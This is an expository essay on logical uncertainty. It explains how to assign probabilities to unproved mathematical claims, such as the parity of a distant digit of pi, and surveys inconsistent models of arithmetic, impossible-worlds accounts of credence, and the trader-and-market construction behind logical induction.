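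A program that stops prints the same output in all models, because a full record of the computation is a proof of its output. For example, a search for a proof of some conjecture gives the same result in all models if it only covers proofs with fewer than a googol symbols. Whether a proof of any length exists can vary between models, because in some models the "proof" may be one of the objects beyond the ordinary numbers.

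Gaifman's theorem therefore counts against the doubter, because no way of weighting the models gives "odd" a probability of one half, just as no weighting of ordinary possible worlds does. Garrabrant and colleagues' *Inductive Coherence* describes coherent credences as what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever.

Nobody knows whether the axioms of arithmetic settle the twin prime conjecture. If they don't, the conjecture is true in some models and false in others, and a mathematician's credence in it can be the weight she gives to the models where it is true. If they do, it has the same truth value in every model, as a claim about a digit of pi does, and her uncertainty can't be spread over models in this way. Her reasons for thinking the conjecture probably true are the same in either case.

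### No program can respect every consequence

No machine can compute coherent credences for a consistent theory as strong as Peano arithmetic, even in principle.

Suppose a program could compute such credences, at least to the nearest tenth. We could then write a second program, D, that computes the credence in the sentence "D prints 0". A standard trick lets D refer to its own text. If the answer is above one half, D prints 1, and otherwise it prints 0. Either way D finishes, so the axioms prove what it printed.

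If D prints 1, coherent credences give "D prints 0" a probability of 0, but D prints 1 only when that probability is above one half. If D prints 0, the probability has to be 1, but D prints 0 only when it is at most one half. Both cases are impossible, so the first program can't exist.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) connect this with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which no program can complete such a theory. We have to choose between credences that nobody can compute and credences that conflict with some consequence of the axioms. A reasoner with the second kind could correct the conflicts as she proves more theorems, but none of the hypotheses she starts with would be fully correct. Demski and Garrabrant warn that updating on one theorem after another can then make her credences swing wildly instead of settling down.

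A program can still approach coherent credences without reaching them. Demski's version draws random sentences and spends a limited time looking for contradictions. When it finds one, it removes the latest sentence and tries again. It searches longer each round, and the proportion of samples containing a given sentence approaches that sentence's prior probability. But according to *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, Sawin and Demski proved that the prior of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation.

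Even an approximation that converges to the right probability may be of little use to someone who has to bet today. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that some probability functions that respect all deductive consequences are computable in the limit, meaning that a procedure produces a sequence of numbers tending to the right one. But the procedure gives no definite information at any finite stage, and the paper calls such functions "wholly unsatisfying" without further guarantees. *Inductive Coherence* raises the worry that an approximation could give a claim about a computation any probability until it ran the computation, then jump to 0 or 1.

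The remedy there is a stricter requirement on the approximations. Suppose a fast program lists groups of three sentences, and in each group the axioms prove that exactly one is true. The credences in each group must then add up to nearly 1 from some point in the list onwards, even if the proofs are much too long to find by then. A reasoner who meets this requirement can learn that "odd" and "even" exclude each other before she can calculate the digits. But a requirement about sums doesn't require her to give one half to each, and her limiting credences still give 1 to the true answer. A logical inductor's limiting beliefs, too, are coherent in Gaifman's sense.

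### Numbers that are equal and unequal

If all consistent worlds agree about the digit, any world where it differs must be inconsistent. In the 1970s the logician Robert Meyer studied arithmetic in a logic where a contradiction doesn't imply everything, and used a finite model to show that his version of arithmetic couldn't prove 0 = 1. Graham Priest later developed a general method for making inconsistent models by merging numbers.

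A small example keeps 0, 1 and 2 as they are and merges all the numbers from 3 upward into one object, "many". Many + 1, 1 + 2, 2 × 2 and many × many all give many, while 0 × many gives 0. An equation is true if some pair of the original numbers makes it true, and false if some pair makes it false, so "many = many" is both true and false.

| Sentence | True in the model? | False in the model? |
|---|---|---|
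| 1 + 1 = 2 | yes | no |
| 1 = 2 | no | yes |
| 3 = 4 | yes | yes |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | yes | yes |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | yes | yes |
| 7 is even | yes | yes |

The contradictions about 3 and 4 don't spread to 1 and 2, because Priest's logic drops some familiar inferences. For example, "3 = 4 or 1 = 2" is true because its first half is, and "3 is not 4" is also true. From these two, ordinary logic lets us infer that 1 = 2, which is simply false. Priest doesn't allow this inference, because it can lead from truths to something that isn't true.

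This model even gives a definite answer to the earlier question about the probability that 1 = 2, given that 7 = 11. The answer is 0, because in this model 7 = 11 is both true and false, while 1 = 2 is not true. The model meets the strong demand because it fixes how much arithmetic still holds under the supposition.

The bettor, however, wants a digit that is odd instead of even, and in this model the digit is both. The number 3,141,592 is many, which equals both 2 × 2 and 2 × 1 + 1. So "N is odd" and "N is even" are both true, and the same holds for the googolth digit and for numbers whose parity is obvious.

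Raising the threshold doesn't help. If we merge only the numbers above some enormous limit, N is either below the limit and keeps its ordinary parity, or above it and is both even and odd. Priest proved that merging keeps every truth true, although it may make some of them false as well. Building an inconsistent model in some other way doesn't help either, as long as the rules for adding and multiplying remain true in it. Calculation needs little more than replacing equals with equals, which Priest's logic permits.

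Weights on such models can't represent her credences either. Suppose N is even, and she puts half her weight on ordinary arithmetic and half on a model where N is both even and odd. This gives "odd" a credence of one half, but it gives "even" a credence of 1, although she has no idea that N is even. Dividing the weight differently between the two worlds doesn't help, because "even" is true in both.

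### Contradictions too distant to find

The logician Rohit Parikh proposed something closer to her situation in 1971. He added a new word, "feasible", to Peano arithmetic, with these axioms:

- 0 is feasible, and so is the successor of any feasible number;
- sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible, and so is any number smaller than a feasible one;
- a certain enormous number isn't feasible.

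The theory is inconsistent, because we can start at 0 and count up to the enormous number. If that number were only a googol, the contradiction would be easy to find. Ten is feasible, so its square is too, and after seven squarings we reach 10¹²⁸, which is more than a googol. But Parikh showed that, for any limit on the length of proofs, we can choose a number so large that no proof within the limit reaches a contradiction. Short proofs in his theory also give no new results about ordinary arithmetic, so someone who never reads a long proof can use it safely.

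The same idea suggests a pair of worlds for the googolth digit of pi. One is Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom "the digit is odd", and the other has "the digit is even" instead. One of these theories is inconsistent, but the obvious way to find out which is to compute the digit, and nobody could finish that calculation. A bettor could therefore assign probability one half to each theory. Unlike Priest's models, this pair has a separate theory for each parity.

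Demski's approximation already works with theories like these. If the calculation takes longer than the time allowed for finding contradictions, some of the random samples will contain "odd" and others "even". Demski points out that the method treats a theorem whose proof is too long the same as a sentence that the axioms leave open. So while the program is running, some of the samples behind its probabilities are inconsistent theories whose contradictions it hasn't yet found.

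The analogy with Parikh has a gap, because he proved that his contradictions have no short proofs, and nobody has proved that the parity of the googolth digit has no short proof. Some clever theorem might let us determine it in a page. The bettor has good evidence that she won't find such a page, but that evidence is about her and other mathematicians, and it could change at any time.

A theory of this kind also leaves most sentences open, so it isn't a world in the strict sense. If the mathematician fills it in by deciding every line of the calculation, the contradiction will be easy to find. Hahn avoids this by having her consider only a finite set of sentences. The mathematician's credences must add up within the set, and two equivalent sentences need the same credence only if a proof of their equivalence uses only sentences in the set. If the set contains "the digit is odd" but leaves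 out the calculation, she can be certain of the axioms and still give that sentence a credence of one half.

She could also give it 0.9, since nothing in the set forbids that. To rule that out, she needs a prior that learns from the digits people have already computed, and Hahn's objection to Demski shows how easily a reasonable-looking prior can fail to learn from them. She can also keep the one half only while the set is small. As she adds sentences, she will eventually include the whole calculation, and then one of the two parities must have probability 0.

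## Impossible worlds as sets of sentences

In Hahn's approach, the bettor eventually loses her credence of one half because she must respect the proofs in her set of sentences. Some philosophers drop that requirement and count any set of sentences as a world, consistent or not. A sentence is true in a world if it belongs to the set. One world contains "the googolth digit of pi is odd" and another contains "the googolth digit of pi is even". Both may also contain the axioms of arithmetic and every correct line of the digit's calculation. Neither world has to contain every sentence as a result, because a set can include some sentences without including what follows from them.

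Leaving a sentence out of a world is different from including its negation. A world can contain both "the digit is odd" and "the digit is not odd", or neither.

### How the proposal developed

The idea comes from the study of knowledge. In 1962 the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed that a person knows whatever is true in every world she can't rule out. If all those worlds are consistent, she is logically omniscient. As Bjerring explains in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Hintikka responded in 1975 by allowing worlds that look possible but are logically impossible.

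Veikko Rantala went further in 1982, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009). In Rantala's impossible worlds, the truth of a complex sentence does not depend on the truth of its parts, so "A or B" can be false where A is true. Priest, who built the inconsistent models of arithmetic, calls these open worlds. Daniel Nolan argued for equally unrestricted worlds in 1997, mainly to make sense of conditionals whose "if" clause is impossible. He built them from the things people think instead of from sentences. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago used impossible worlds in a 2019 account of all-or-nothing belief.

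Such worlds remove logical omniscience. Suppose someone knows the axioms of arithmetic but not that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite. The axioms entail that it is, so no consistent world can represent her ignorance, but a world that contains the axioms and omits "2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite" can. If she hasn't ruled that world out, she doesn't know that the number is composite. The same method works for any other consequence, however obvious, so it can even describe someone who knows A and knows B but doesn't know "A and B".

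### Putting weights on impossible worlds

Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare this method with other ways of representing people who miss logical consequences. One alternative keeps the consistent worlds and adds a list of sentences that the person is aware of. She then knows a sentence only if it is on the list and true in all the worlds she considers possible. For knowledge alone, the two methods are equally flexible, provided that a person may consider no world possible at all. But a person with credences must give weight to some world, so she must consider at least one possible, and the two methods are then no longer equally flexible.

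In Halpern and Pucella's example, Alice doesn't know whether a certain number is prime. Suppose it is. The rival method can describe her with a single world where the number is prime, leaving "the number is prime" off her list. This correctly implies that she doesn't know the number is prime. However, it doesn't represent that she thinks the number might be composite, and it assigns probability 1 to the number being prime because all the weight is on one world. With impossible worlds, we can add a world where the number is composite and divide the weight between the two.

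Halpern and Pucella then prove that, with impossible worlds, the only constraint on a person's credences is that each must be between 0 and 1. The weights on the worlds still add up to 1, but her credences in a claim and its negation can add up to more than 1 if some weight is on a world that contains both, or to less than 1 if some is on a world that contains neither.

Elliott gives a recipe for finding the weights. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in p, 0.5 in q and 0.6 in "p and q". This breaks the axioms, because "p and q" implies p. It is also the bias that Michael, the commenter under *Hand vs Fingers*, expected from people who reason about impossible cases. To fit these credences, the recipe puts 0.5 on a world that contains all three sentences. This accounts for all the credence in p and in q, but leaves 0.1 for "p and q", which goes on a world that contains only that sentence.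 The remaining 0.4 goes on a world that contains none of the three.

The usual betting argument fails against this person once we count such worlds. She will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if "p and q" is true, and sell a similar ticket on p for $50. Together these trades cost her $10, and in every consistent world she gets nothing back. But in the world that contains only "p and q", she collects $100 and owes nothing. That world has a weight of 0.1, so the chance of $100 is worth exactly the $10 she paid. If every set of sentences counts as a possible outcome, no prices between $0 and $100 for such tickets guarantee a loss.

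### Two people with the same credences

Other weights produce the same three credences. Suppose Carla uses the weights from Elliott's recipe and Dan uses different ones:

| What the world contains | Carla's weight | Dan's weight |
|---|---|---|
| p, q and "p and q" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| p and q, but not "p and q" | 0 | 0.4 |
| only "p and q" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| none of the three | 0.4 | 0 |

Carla and Dan both have credence 0.5 in p, 0.5 in q and 0.6 in "p and q". They then notice that "p and q" implies p, so they delete the world that contains only "p and q" and scale up the rest. Carla ends up with a credence of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, in all three sentences. Dan becomes certain of p and of q, and his credence in "p and q" falls to 0.2.

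In ordinary probability theory, credences in p, q and "p and q" determine the weights of all four combinations of true and false, so two people who agree on those credences can't react differently to the same discovery about p and q. With unrestricted worlds they can, because the reaction also depends on weights that the credences don't determine.

The dispute began with a demand to know what else is true in worlds with a different digit. Every such question now has an answer, because a world is just a list of sentences, but any other answer is available from another list. If any credences fit some weights, we learn nothing from the worlds about which credences are reasonable until somebody excludes some worlds or says how to weight them. Soares and Fallenstein's question about priors is therefore still open.

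Halpern and Pucella recognise that it isn't always clear which impossible worlds to use. Hintikka recommended Rantala's earlier "urn models", in which the stock of objects can change while someone works through a sentence. Halpern and Pucella reply that neither urn models nor other proposals generate the worlds needed for an example as simple as Alice's.

They themselves suggest describing the worlds only in outline. If Alice cares about the primality of k numbers, she starts with 2ᵏ worlds, one for each combination of answers, and doesn't specify how multiplication works in each. She removes the clearly impossible ones with a quick test, which might establish that 3 is prime but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1, a number with more than seven million digits, is prime. As she thinks longer, she removes more.

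This is much like the robot that deletes combinations as it proves theorems. Equal weights would give every large number an even chance of being prime, which is far too high. Alice therefore has to base her starting weights on what she knows about primes.

### Credences that nobody can put into words

Carla gives weight 0.5 to the worlds that contain both p and "p and q", while Dan gives them 0.1. In ordinary probability theory, they would be disagreeing about the probability of the conjunction "p and (p and q)". Here they can't be, because that conjunction is just another sentence that a world may contain or lack, and some worlds contain it without containing p.

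Elliott thinks this difficulty is general. Imagine a precise language, perhaps much richer than English, with a sentence for everything that a person believes or partly believes. A set of worlds is expressible if it contains exactly the worlds where some sentence of the language is true. Elliott's argument goes like this:

1. In the standard theory, anyone who has a credence in a set of worlds also has one in its complement, the set of all the other worlds. Anyone who has credences in two sets also has one in their overlap.
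2. The complement of the worlds where "roses are red" is true consists of the worlds that lack this sentence.
3. No sentence is true in exactly those worlds. "Roses are not red" doesn't work, because some worlds contain it along with "roses are red" and others contain neither. Every other candidate fails too, since some world contains both it and "roses are red".
4. So every expressible set has an inexpressible complement, and a person has credences in at least as many inexpressible sets as expressible ones.

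The imbalance can be far greater than step 4 requires. A toy language whose only sentences are p, q and "p and q" has 2³ = 8 worlds, and these form 2⁸ = 256 sets. Each sentence corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true, and we can build all 256 sets from these three by taking complements and intersections. A person with credences in the three sentences therefore also has credences in 253 other sets, which no sentence of the language expresses.

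### What happens when we exclude some worlds

We could try to make all these sets expressible by throwing out some worlds. Every sentence S would then need a partner T that is true in exactly the worlds where S isn't. To work out what T could be, Elliott assumes that for any three jointly consistent sentences, some remaining world contains all three but no sentence that directly negates, or is directly negated by, any of them. This assumption seems harmless, because a person can surely be more than two-thirds confident of each of three consistent claims. Each claim is then missing only from worlds with less than a third of the total weight, so worlds that contain all three must have some weight.

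If S and T were consistent with each other, some world would contain both, and T wouldn't be the partner of S. If "not S" didn't imply T, it would be consistent with "not T", so some world would contain both of these and neither S nor T, which is also forbidden. So T must be logically equivalent to "not S". By similar reasoning, the sentence for the overlap of two sets must be equivalent to the "and" of their sentences.

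This still leaves a choice among equivalent sentences. The partner of S could be "not not not S", but then everyone would infallibly add or remove six negations at a time, yet might make mistakes with two. Elliott sees no reason to think that anyone reasons like that. The natural choices are "not S" for the partner and "S and T" for the overlap. Each world then contains exactly one of S and "not S", and it contains "S and T" only if it contains both S and T. This excludes the world that contains only "p and q", so the remaining worlds cannot represent a person who gives "p and q" a higher credence than p.

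People in this restricted theory are certain of every tautology that uses only "not" and "and". They may still make mistakes with "or" and "if", as long as these words aren't defined in terms of "not" and "and". But every inference in propositional logic has an equivalent that uses only "not" and "and". Someone could therefore be infallible about the rewritten inference and unreliable about the original, which isn't much of an improvement on logical omniscience.

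The restrictions still allow a bettor to have a credence of one half that a digit of pi is odd. They don't constrain a sentence such as "the digit is odd", which contains neither "and" nor "not", so it can be true in some worlds and false in others, even if every world contains the axioms of arithmetic. Her position is roughly that of Garber's reasoner, who must know every tautology but not every digit. The argument establishes restrictions only for "not" and "and", though Elliott thinks that they plausibly lead to the whole of classical logic. If that includes the logic of "every" and "some", the axioms would settle the digit in every world and the bettor would lose her credence of one half.

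### Ways to resist the argument

One could deny that people can express everything they think. Conscious experience may have features that nobody can put into words, and some philosophers have found paradoxical thoughts that resist expression. Elliott is willing to grant these cases because they are rare or concern special subjects. But the inexpressible sets turn up everywhere, including in thoughts about roses. If a person had a credence in the set of worlds that lack "roses are red", and this wasn't a credence that roses are not red, it is hard to say what she would be thinking. The problem is worse for Nolan because his worlds consist of the things people can think, so an inexpressible set corresponds to nothing that anyone could think. Elliott notes that Nolan was aware of this.

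A referee for Elliott's paper objected to the assumption about three sentences, since one person might not be able to think three very complicated thoughts at once. Elliott replies that we can limit the assumption to thoughts that a person can have together. Anyone with a credence in S automatically has one in its complement, so she must be able to think both together, and the argument still works for that pair.

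Another suggestion is to read the credence in a complement as something other than a belief, such as a degree of rejection. If Carla gives p a credence of 0.5, then the 0.5 on the worlds without p would measure how strongly she rejects p. This works for complements of expressible sets, but not for the overlap of p and "p and q", because neither the overlap nor its complement is expressible.

We could also give up step 1 and assign credences only to sentences. De Finetti's betting setup allows this, since his Bookie prices only the claims on a list. Elliott objects first that many theorems that derive numerical credences from a person's choices or comparisons need complements and unions. His second objection is that the weights on worlds would no longer measure anything in the person's mind, because no sentence is true in just one world. The weights would just be a complicated way of listing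 her credences. Elliott credits a similar complaint about all-or-nothing belief to Bjerring and Wolfgang Schwarz.

The second objection is more damaging here. In Elliott's recipe, we start from the credences and choose weights to fit them. This technically meets the demand for worlds, but the worlds don't explain any of the credences, and a critic who thinks probability never needed worlds could accept them.

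Elliott would rather keep the standard theory and accept that it treats people as more coherent than they seem, perhaps with some changes that don't involve impossible worlds. This may reasonably describe how people think about roses, but it is less attractive for someone who has to bet on a digit before computing it.

### Keeping out only the obvious impossibilities

Many people once took seriously a world where Fermat's Last Theorem is false, though nobody does the same for a world where it is both raining and not raining. In a letter to Priest that Bjerring quotes, Lewis wrote that he could reason about "subtly impossible situations", rejecting any that led fairly to blatant impossibilities. But he admitted that he didn't understand the distinction between subtle and blatant impossibilities. If somebody could draw it, the bettor could keep both parities while excluding Carla's and Dan's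 stranger worlds.

Requiring worlds to obey a weaker logic helps little with pi. If the logic still lets people calculate, the true digit appears in every world, as it did in Priest's models. In 1980 Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom constructed impossible worlds by superposing two possible ones. One such world contains "I am 1.7 metres tall" and "I am 1.9 metres tall", but not the two joined by "and". Since all possible worlds agree about pi, superposing them never produces a different digit.

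Bjerring proves that another natural approach fails. A world is maximal if, for every sentence, it contains that sentence or its negation. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if it contains a sentence and its negation, or would after one application of a basic rule of propositional logic. Bjerring shows that every inconsistent maximal world is blatantly inconsistent.

Because a maximal world must contain every sentence or its negation, a contradiction that would otherwise take several steps to derive can be derived in one. For example, the sentences A, "if A then B", "if B then C" and "not C" are inconsistent, but it takes two steps to reach a contradiction, so the set is only subtly inconsistent. A maximal world that contains these four must also contain B or "not B". If it contains B, then B and "if B then C" give C in one step, which contradicts "not C". If it contains "not B",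 then A and "if A then B" give B in one step, which contradicts "not B".

In general, we can try to read off a consistent assignment of true and false from the simplest sentences in a maximal world. This works if the world contains exactly one of each sentence and its negation, and contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B. An inconsistent world must therefore break one of these conditions somewhere, and a single step is enough to expose the break. (For this, Bjerring includes a rule that takes us directly from "not (if A then B)" to both A and "not B".)

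The theorem covers only propositional logic, though Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics. Calculations, at least, behave the same way. In the universe with sixteen states, a world where seed 7 gives tails must contain a list of five values, at least one of which breaks the rule for getting each value from the one before. A world with a wrong digit of pi must also break a rule of the calculation somewhere, if it contains every line of that calculation.

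The solution is to allow incomplete worlds, which for some sentences contain neither the sentence nor its negation. A world that contains the four sentences above and neither B nor "not B" is inconsistent without being blatantly so. Bjerring leaves this possibility open but sees problems with it. A world that contains only "A and B" is too incomplete for a sensible person to take seriously, since it lacks even A. Anyone who uses incomplete worlds therefore needs to say how incomplete they may be.

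### Oversights that nobody can locate

That limit is hard to set. If a world must contain every trivial consequence of what it contains, it must also contain the trivial consequences of those, and so on until it contains every consequence. Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, states the puzzle without mentioning worlds. A rational person seems to know the trivial consequences of what she knows. Every logical consequence can be reached through a chain of trivial ones, yet nobody knows them all. So each of us must miss some trivial consequence of what we know, but missing any particular one seems irrational.

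Jago compares this with the puzzle about vague words. If guests at a party help themselves to sweets, someone who takes 3 isn't greedy and someone who takes 1,000 is, but nobody can name the smallest number that makes a guest greedy. Similarly, Jago argues, a person's knowledge runs out somewhere along a long proof, but there is never a definite fact that it runs out at a particular step. The boundary between obvious and subtle impossibilities is also vague. In *Logical information and epistemic space* (2009), Jago had already proposed starting from open worlds and keeping only those that aren't obviously impossible, with no sharp cutoff.

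Jago's worlds can be incomplete, so Bjerring's theorem doesn't apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a different worry, that Jago's account relies partly on proof rules and the length of a proof may be a poor guide to how obvious its conclusion is. A long proof can be easy if it is repetitive, and a short one can depend on a step that hardly anyone would think of.

Credences make it easier to describe an oversight that can't be traced to a single step. Suppose someone considers a premise and a chain of 100 trivial steps from it, and gives equal weight to 100 worlds. The first world contains only the premise, the second contains the premise and the first conclusion, and so on up to a world that lacks only the last conclusion. She is then certain of the premise, but gives 0.99 to the first conclusion, 0.5 to the fiftieth, and 0 to the last. Her credence drops by only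 0.01 at each step, so it would be unfair to accuse her of a blunder at any particular one.

However, each of the 100 worlds omits a trivial consequence of the sentences it contains. If we exclude every world that does this, we exclude all 100. Jago's vague boundary would let us avoid saying that any of them is definitely excluded, but then her credences are unclear, because they depend on the weight on worlds that may or may not count.

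### Ruling worlds out by reasoning

Some recent theories instead model what a person could work out. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper aim to describe people who are logically competent without being omniscient. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if a conclusion follows in n steps from what a person knows, she needn't already know it, but some n-step chain of reasoning would lead her to know it. As she reasons, she eliminates impossible worlds that she had left open. Mai (2024) develops another logic of knowledge that uses open worlds and compares it with theirs.

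These are theories of knowledge, but Richard Pettigrew applied a similar idea to credences in 2021. His "personally possible" worlds are those that a person with limited reasoning ability hasn't yet ruled out, and the encyclopedia classes them as open worlds. The person's credences need to respect only the consequences that hold in all of these worlds. This resembles Hacking's rule that a person must respect an implication only once she has proved it. The bettor may keep worlds of either parity until she finds a proof or does the calculation. Anyone who has noticed that "p and q" implies p must drop the worlds where "p and q" is true but p isn't.

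Excluding worlds in this way rules out some combinations but doesn't determine how she should weight the rest. Carla and Dan both followed the rule when they deleted the world containing only "p and q", and doing so made Dan certain of p.

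## How logical induction uses worlds

Logical induction also rules out worlds as proofs come in, but it never puts weights on them. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's credences as prices for bets, and they use the worlds left on a given day only to work out how much each bettor might have won or lost. Carla and Dan therefore have no hidden weights to disagree about. But until a proof settles a digit of pi, that digit has the wrong value in some of the remaining worlds.

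### Prices, theorems and traders

We can picture a reasoner with a very large spreadsheet. Each row is a sentence of some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and each column is a day. On day n she fills in the nth column with prices from 0 to 1. A price of 0.75 means she will buy or sell a share in that sentence for 75 cents, where a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The sequence of columns is called a market.

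The reasoner has to write her prices down because the theory distinguishes what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count a long row of ones to tell whether its sum is even.

A deductive process is a program that publishes a growing list of theorems and never removes any. The list is D₁ on the first day, D₂ on the second, and so on. The process could stand for a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can see the list, and her prices should become sensible long before the list settles the question.

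A trader is a strategy for betting against her. Each day it produces an order, such as "buy three shares of A and sell two of B", based on the prices so far. The strategy must be efficiently computable, which means the time needed to compute the order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The order must also vary continuously with the prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses 50 cents.

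A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. This condition is weaker than the ban on Dutch books, which rules out any certain loss, however hard it is to find. In Yuan's loose explanation, a bookie with limited computing power can't win unlimited amounts without taking unlimited risks.

### Worlds that nobody has ruled out

Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted, which we need in order to say what a trader has won or risked. They define a world as "any truth assignment", meaning any way of marking every sentence of the language true or false. Worlds are "not necessarily consistent", and they note that this use of the word is nonstandard. They allow inconsistent worlds because a reasoner with limited time can't immediately tell which assignments are inconsistent.

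On day n, we value a trader's shares using only some of these worlds, which we can call the plausible worlds of that day. A world is plausible on day n if it marks every sentence in Dₙ true and is propositionally consistent, meaning that it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, it must mark "A and B" true exactly when it marks both A and B true.

A plausible world can get arithmetic badly wrong, because the rules for "and", "or" and "not" don't apply to anything inside an equation or to what follows the words "for every number". On an early day, a plausible world might mark "x + 0 = x for every number x" true and "5 + 0 = 5" false. That world stops being plausible when the deductive process publishes "if x + 0 = x for every number x, then 5 + 0 = 5".

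The googolth digit of pi is odd in some plausible worlds and even in others until the published theorems settle it. Worlds with the wrong digit contain a mistake somewhere in the calculation, but the theorems published so far don't expose it.

We can now define exploitation. Let Tᵢ be the trades that a trader makes on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value of all its trades up to day n if the world W is right. The trader exploits the market if the set of numbers

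W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n,

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, its plausible losses stay within some fixed amount while its plausible gains grow without end.

### Selling both answers

Let prg be a program that takes a number and prints a number. "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" can't both be true, but suppose the reasoner hasn't noticed this and prices a share in each at 70 cents. A trader sells her one share of each and collects $1.40. The trader will owe her $1 for each sentence that is true.

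| "prg(7)=0" | "prg(7)=1" | Trader's net worth |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | $1.40 |
| true | false | $0.40 |
| false | true | $0.40 |
| true | true | −$0.60 |

At first there are plausible worlds for all four rows, so the trader may be 60 cents down. The last row counts however unlikely it seems, because the rows have no probabilities. Then the deductive process publishes the theorem that the two sentences aren't both true. The worlds in the last row are no longer plausible, and the trader is at least 40 cents ahead in every world that remains, although nobody has run the program.

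Exploitation requires a profit with no upper limit, so a single profit of 40 cents doesn't count. But suppose the prices stay at 70 cents and the trader sells another pair every day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader's worst plausible position is a loss of $5.40, on day 9. On day 10 the trader is at least $4 ahead in every plausible world, and it gains at least 40 cents a day after that. This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep both prices at 70 cents forever.

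If the two sentences were unrelated and nobody ever settled either of them, the trader's worst possible loss would grow by 60 cents every day. Selling pairs then wouldn't count as exploitation, however much the trader gained in the worlds where both sentences are false.

A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process outputs "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The trader is then at least $5 ahead, even though no proof will ever show which shares are valuable.

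### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor for any deductive process. Their proof sets a market maker against a trading firm.

The market maker takes one trader's strategy for the day and looks for prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. One way to adjust prices is to raise the price of every sentence the trader would buy and lower the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which this adjustment changes nothing. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain in any world. The program only approximates these prices, but closely enough to keep the trader's gain on day n to at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, which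 adds up to no more than $1 over all days.

Without continuity, there could be no price that stops a trader from winning, because some sentences are about the market itself. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would win whatever the price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between.

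The trading firm combines all the efficiently computable traders. It includes each one with a budget of $1, again with $2, and so on, giving less weight to later traders and larger budgets. The budget limits what a trader can lose in plausible worlds. For example, a trader with a budget of $3 that has sold four pairs of prg(7) shares is $2.40 down in the worst plausible worlds, so it has only 60 cents left to risk there. When the theorem excludes those worlds, the trader is $1.60 ahead in the worst remaining worlds and can risk $4.60.

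If any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, so does the firm, because the firm's other members can lose at most $2 in total. The market maker sets its prices to prevent the firm from exploiting the market, so no efficiently computable trader can exploit it either.

The two halves of this proof use worlds differently. The market maker limits the firm's gains in every truth assignment, including those that mark both A and "not A" true, without using the published theorems. The theorems affect prices only through the budgets, by ruling out worlds where a trader would be in debt.

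### What the criterion guarantees

In a logical inductor, the price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent and correspond to weights on complete consistent theories, so the price of "the googolth digit of pi is odd" converges to 0 or 1.

A reasoner that only had to be coherent in the limit could still charge $1 for both prg(7) sentences until somebody ran the program. Logical inductors do better, at least when a question belongs to a long series of similar ones.

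Suppose a program called prg always prints 0, 1 or 2. The axioms can prove this for any particular input but not for all inputs at once, and running prg on input n may take far longer than n days. A logical inductor's price on day n for "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n increases, and so does the total price of the three separate answers. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the total price of the seven approaches $3, even if the reasoner can't tell which three are true.

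The result for pi concerns claims that certain digits are 7. The Ackermann function gives their positions, and it grows so quickly that the digits soon become infeasible to calculate. Suppose that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can select infinitely many of these claims so that the long-run fraction of true ones differs from one in ten. Then the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share in each claim and make an average profit of 5 cents per share.

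The trader would have to limit its open bets and wait for the deductive process to settle some of them. If it sold a thousand of these shares before any theorems about the digits were published, there would be a plausible world where all thousand digits are 7. In that world, it would have collected $150 and would owe $1,000.

This gives a better reason for pricing each digit at 10 cents than Seidenfeld and colleagues' test, in which the Gambler already knows pi. A trader can exploit only patterns it can find efficiently. If the digits are hard to predict, it can exploit a price of 0.9 for "odd" but not a price of 0.5. But nobody has proved that the digits are hard to predict.

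Good prices can also match outcomes poorly for a while. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, the truth of the first sentence depends on whether a certain remote digit is even, the next ten sentences all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. If the digits are hard to predict, 50 cents is the right price for each sentence. But if the tenth of these digits is even, a billion sentences in a row will be true, and the reasoner will have priced each at about 50 cents.

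### Guarantees without dates

Almost all of these results are about the values that prices approach, not how quickly they approach them. If someone set every price to zero on day 23 and left prices on all other days unchanged, the market would still be a logical inductor. The theory therefore guarantees nothing about the price of a claim about the googolth digit today, or on any other day we choose in advance.

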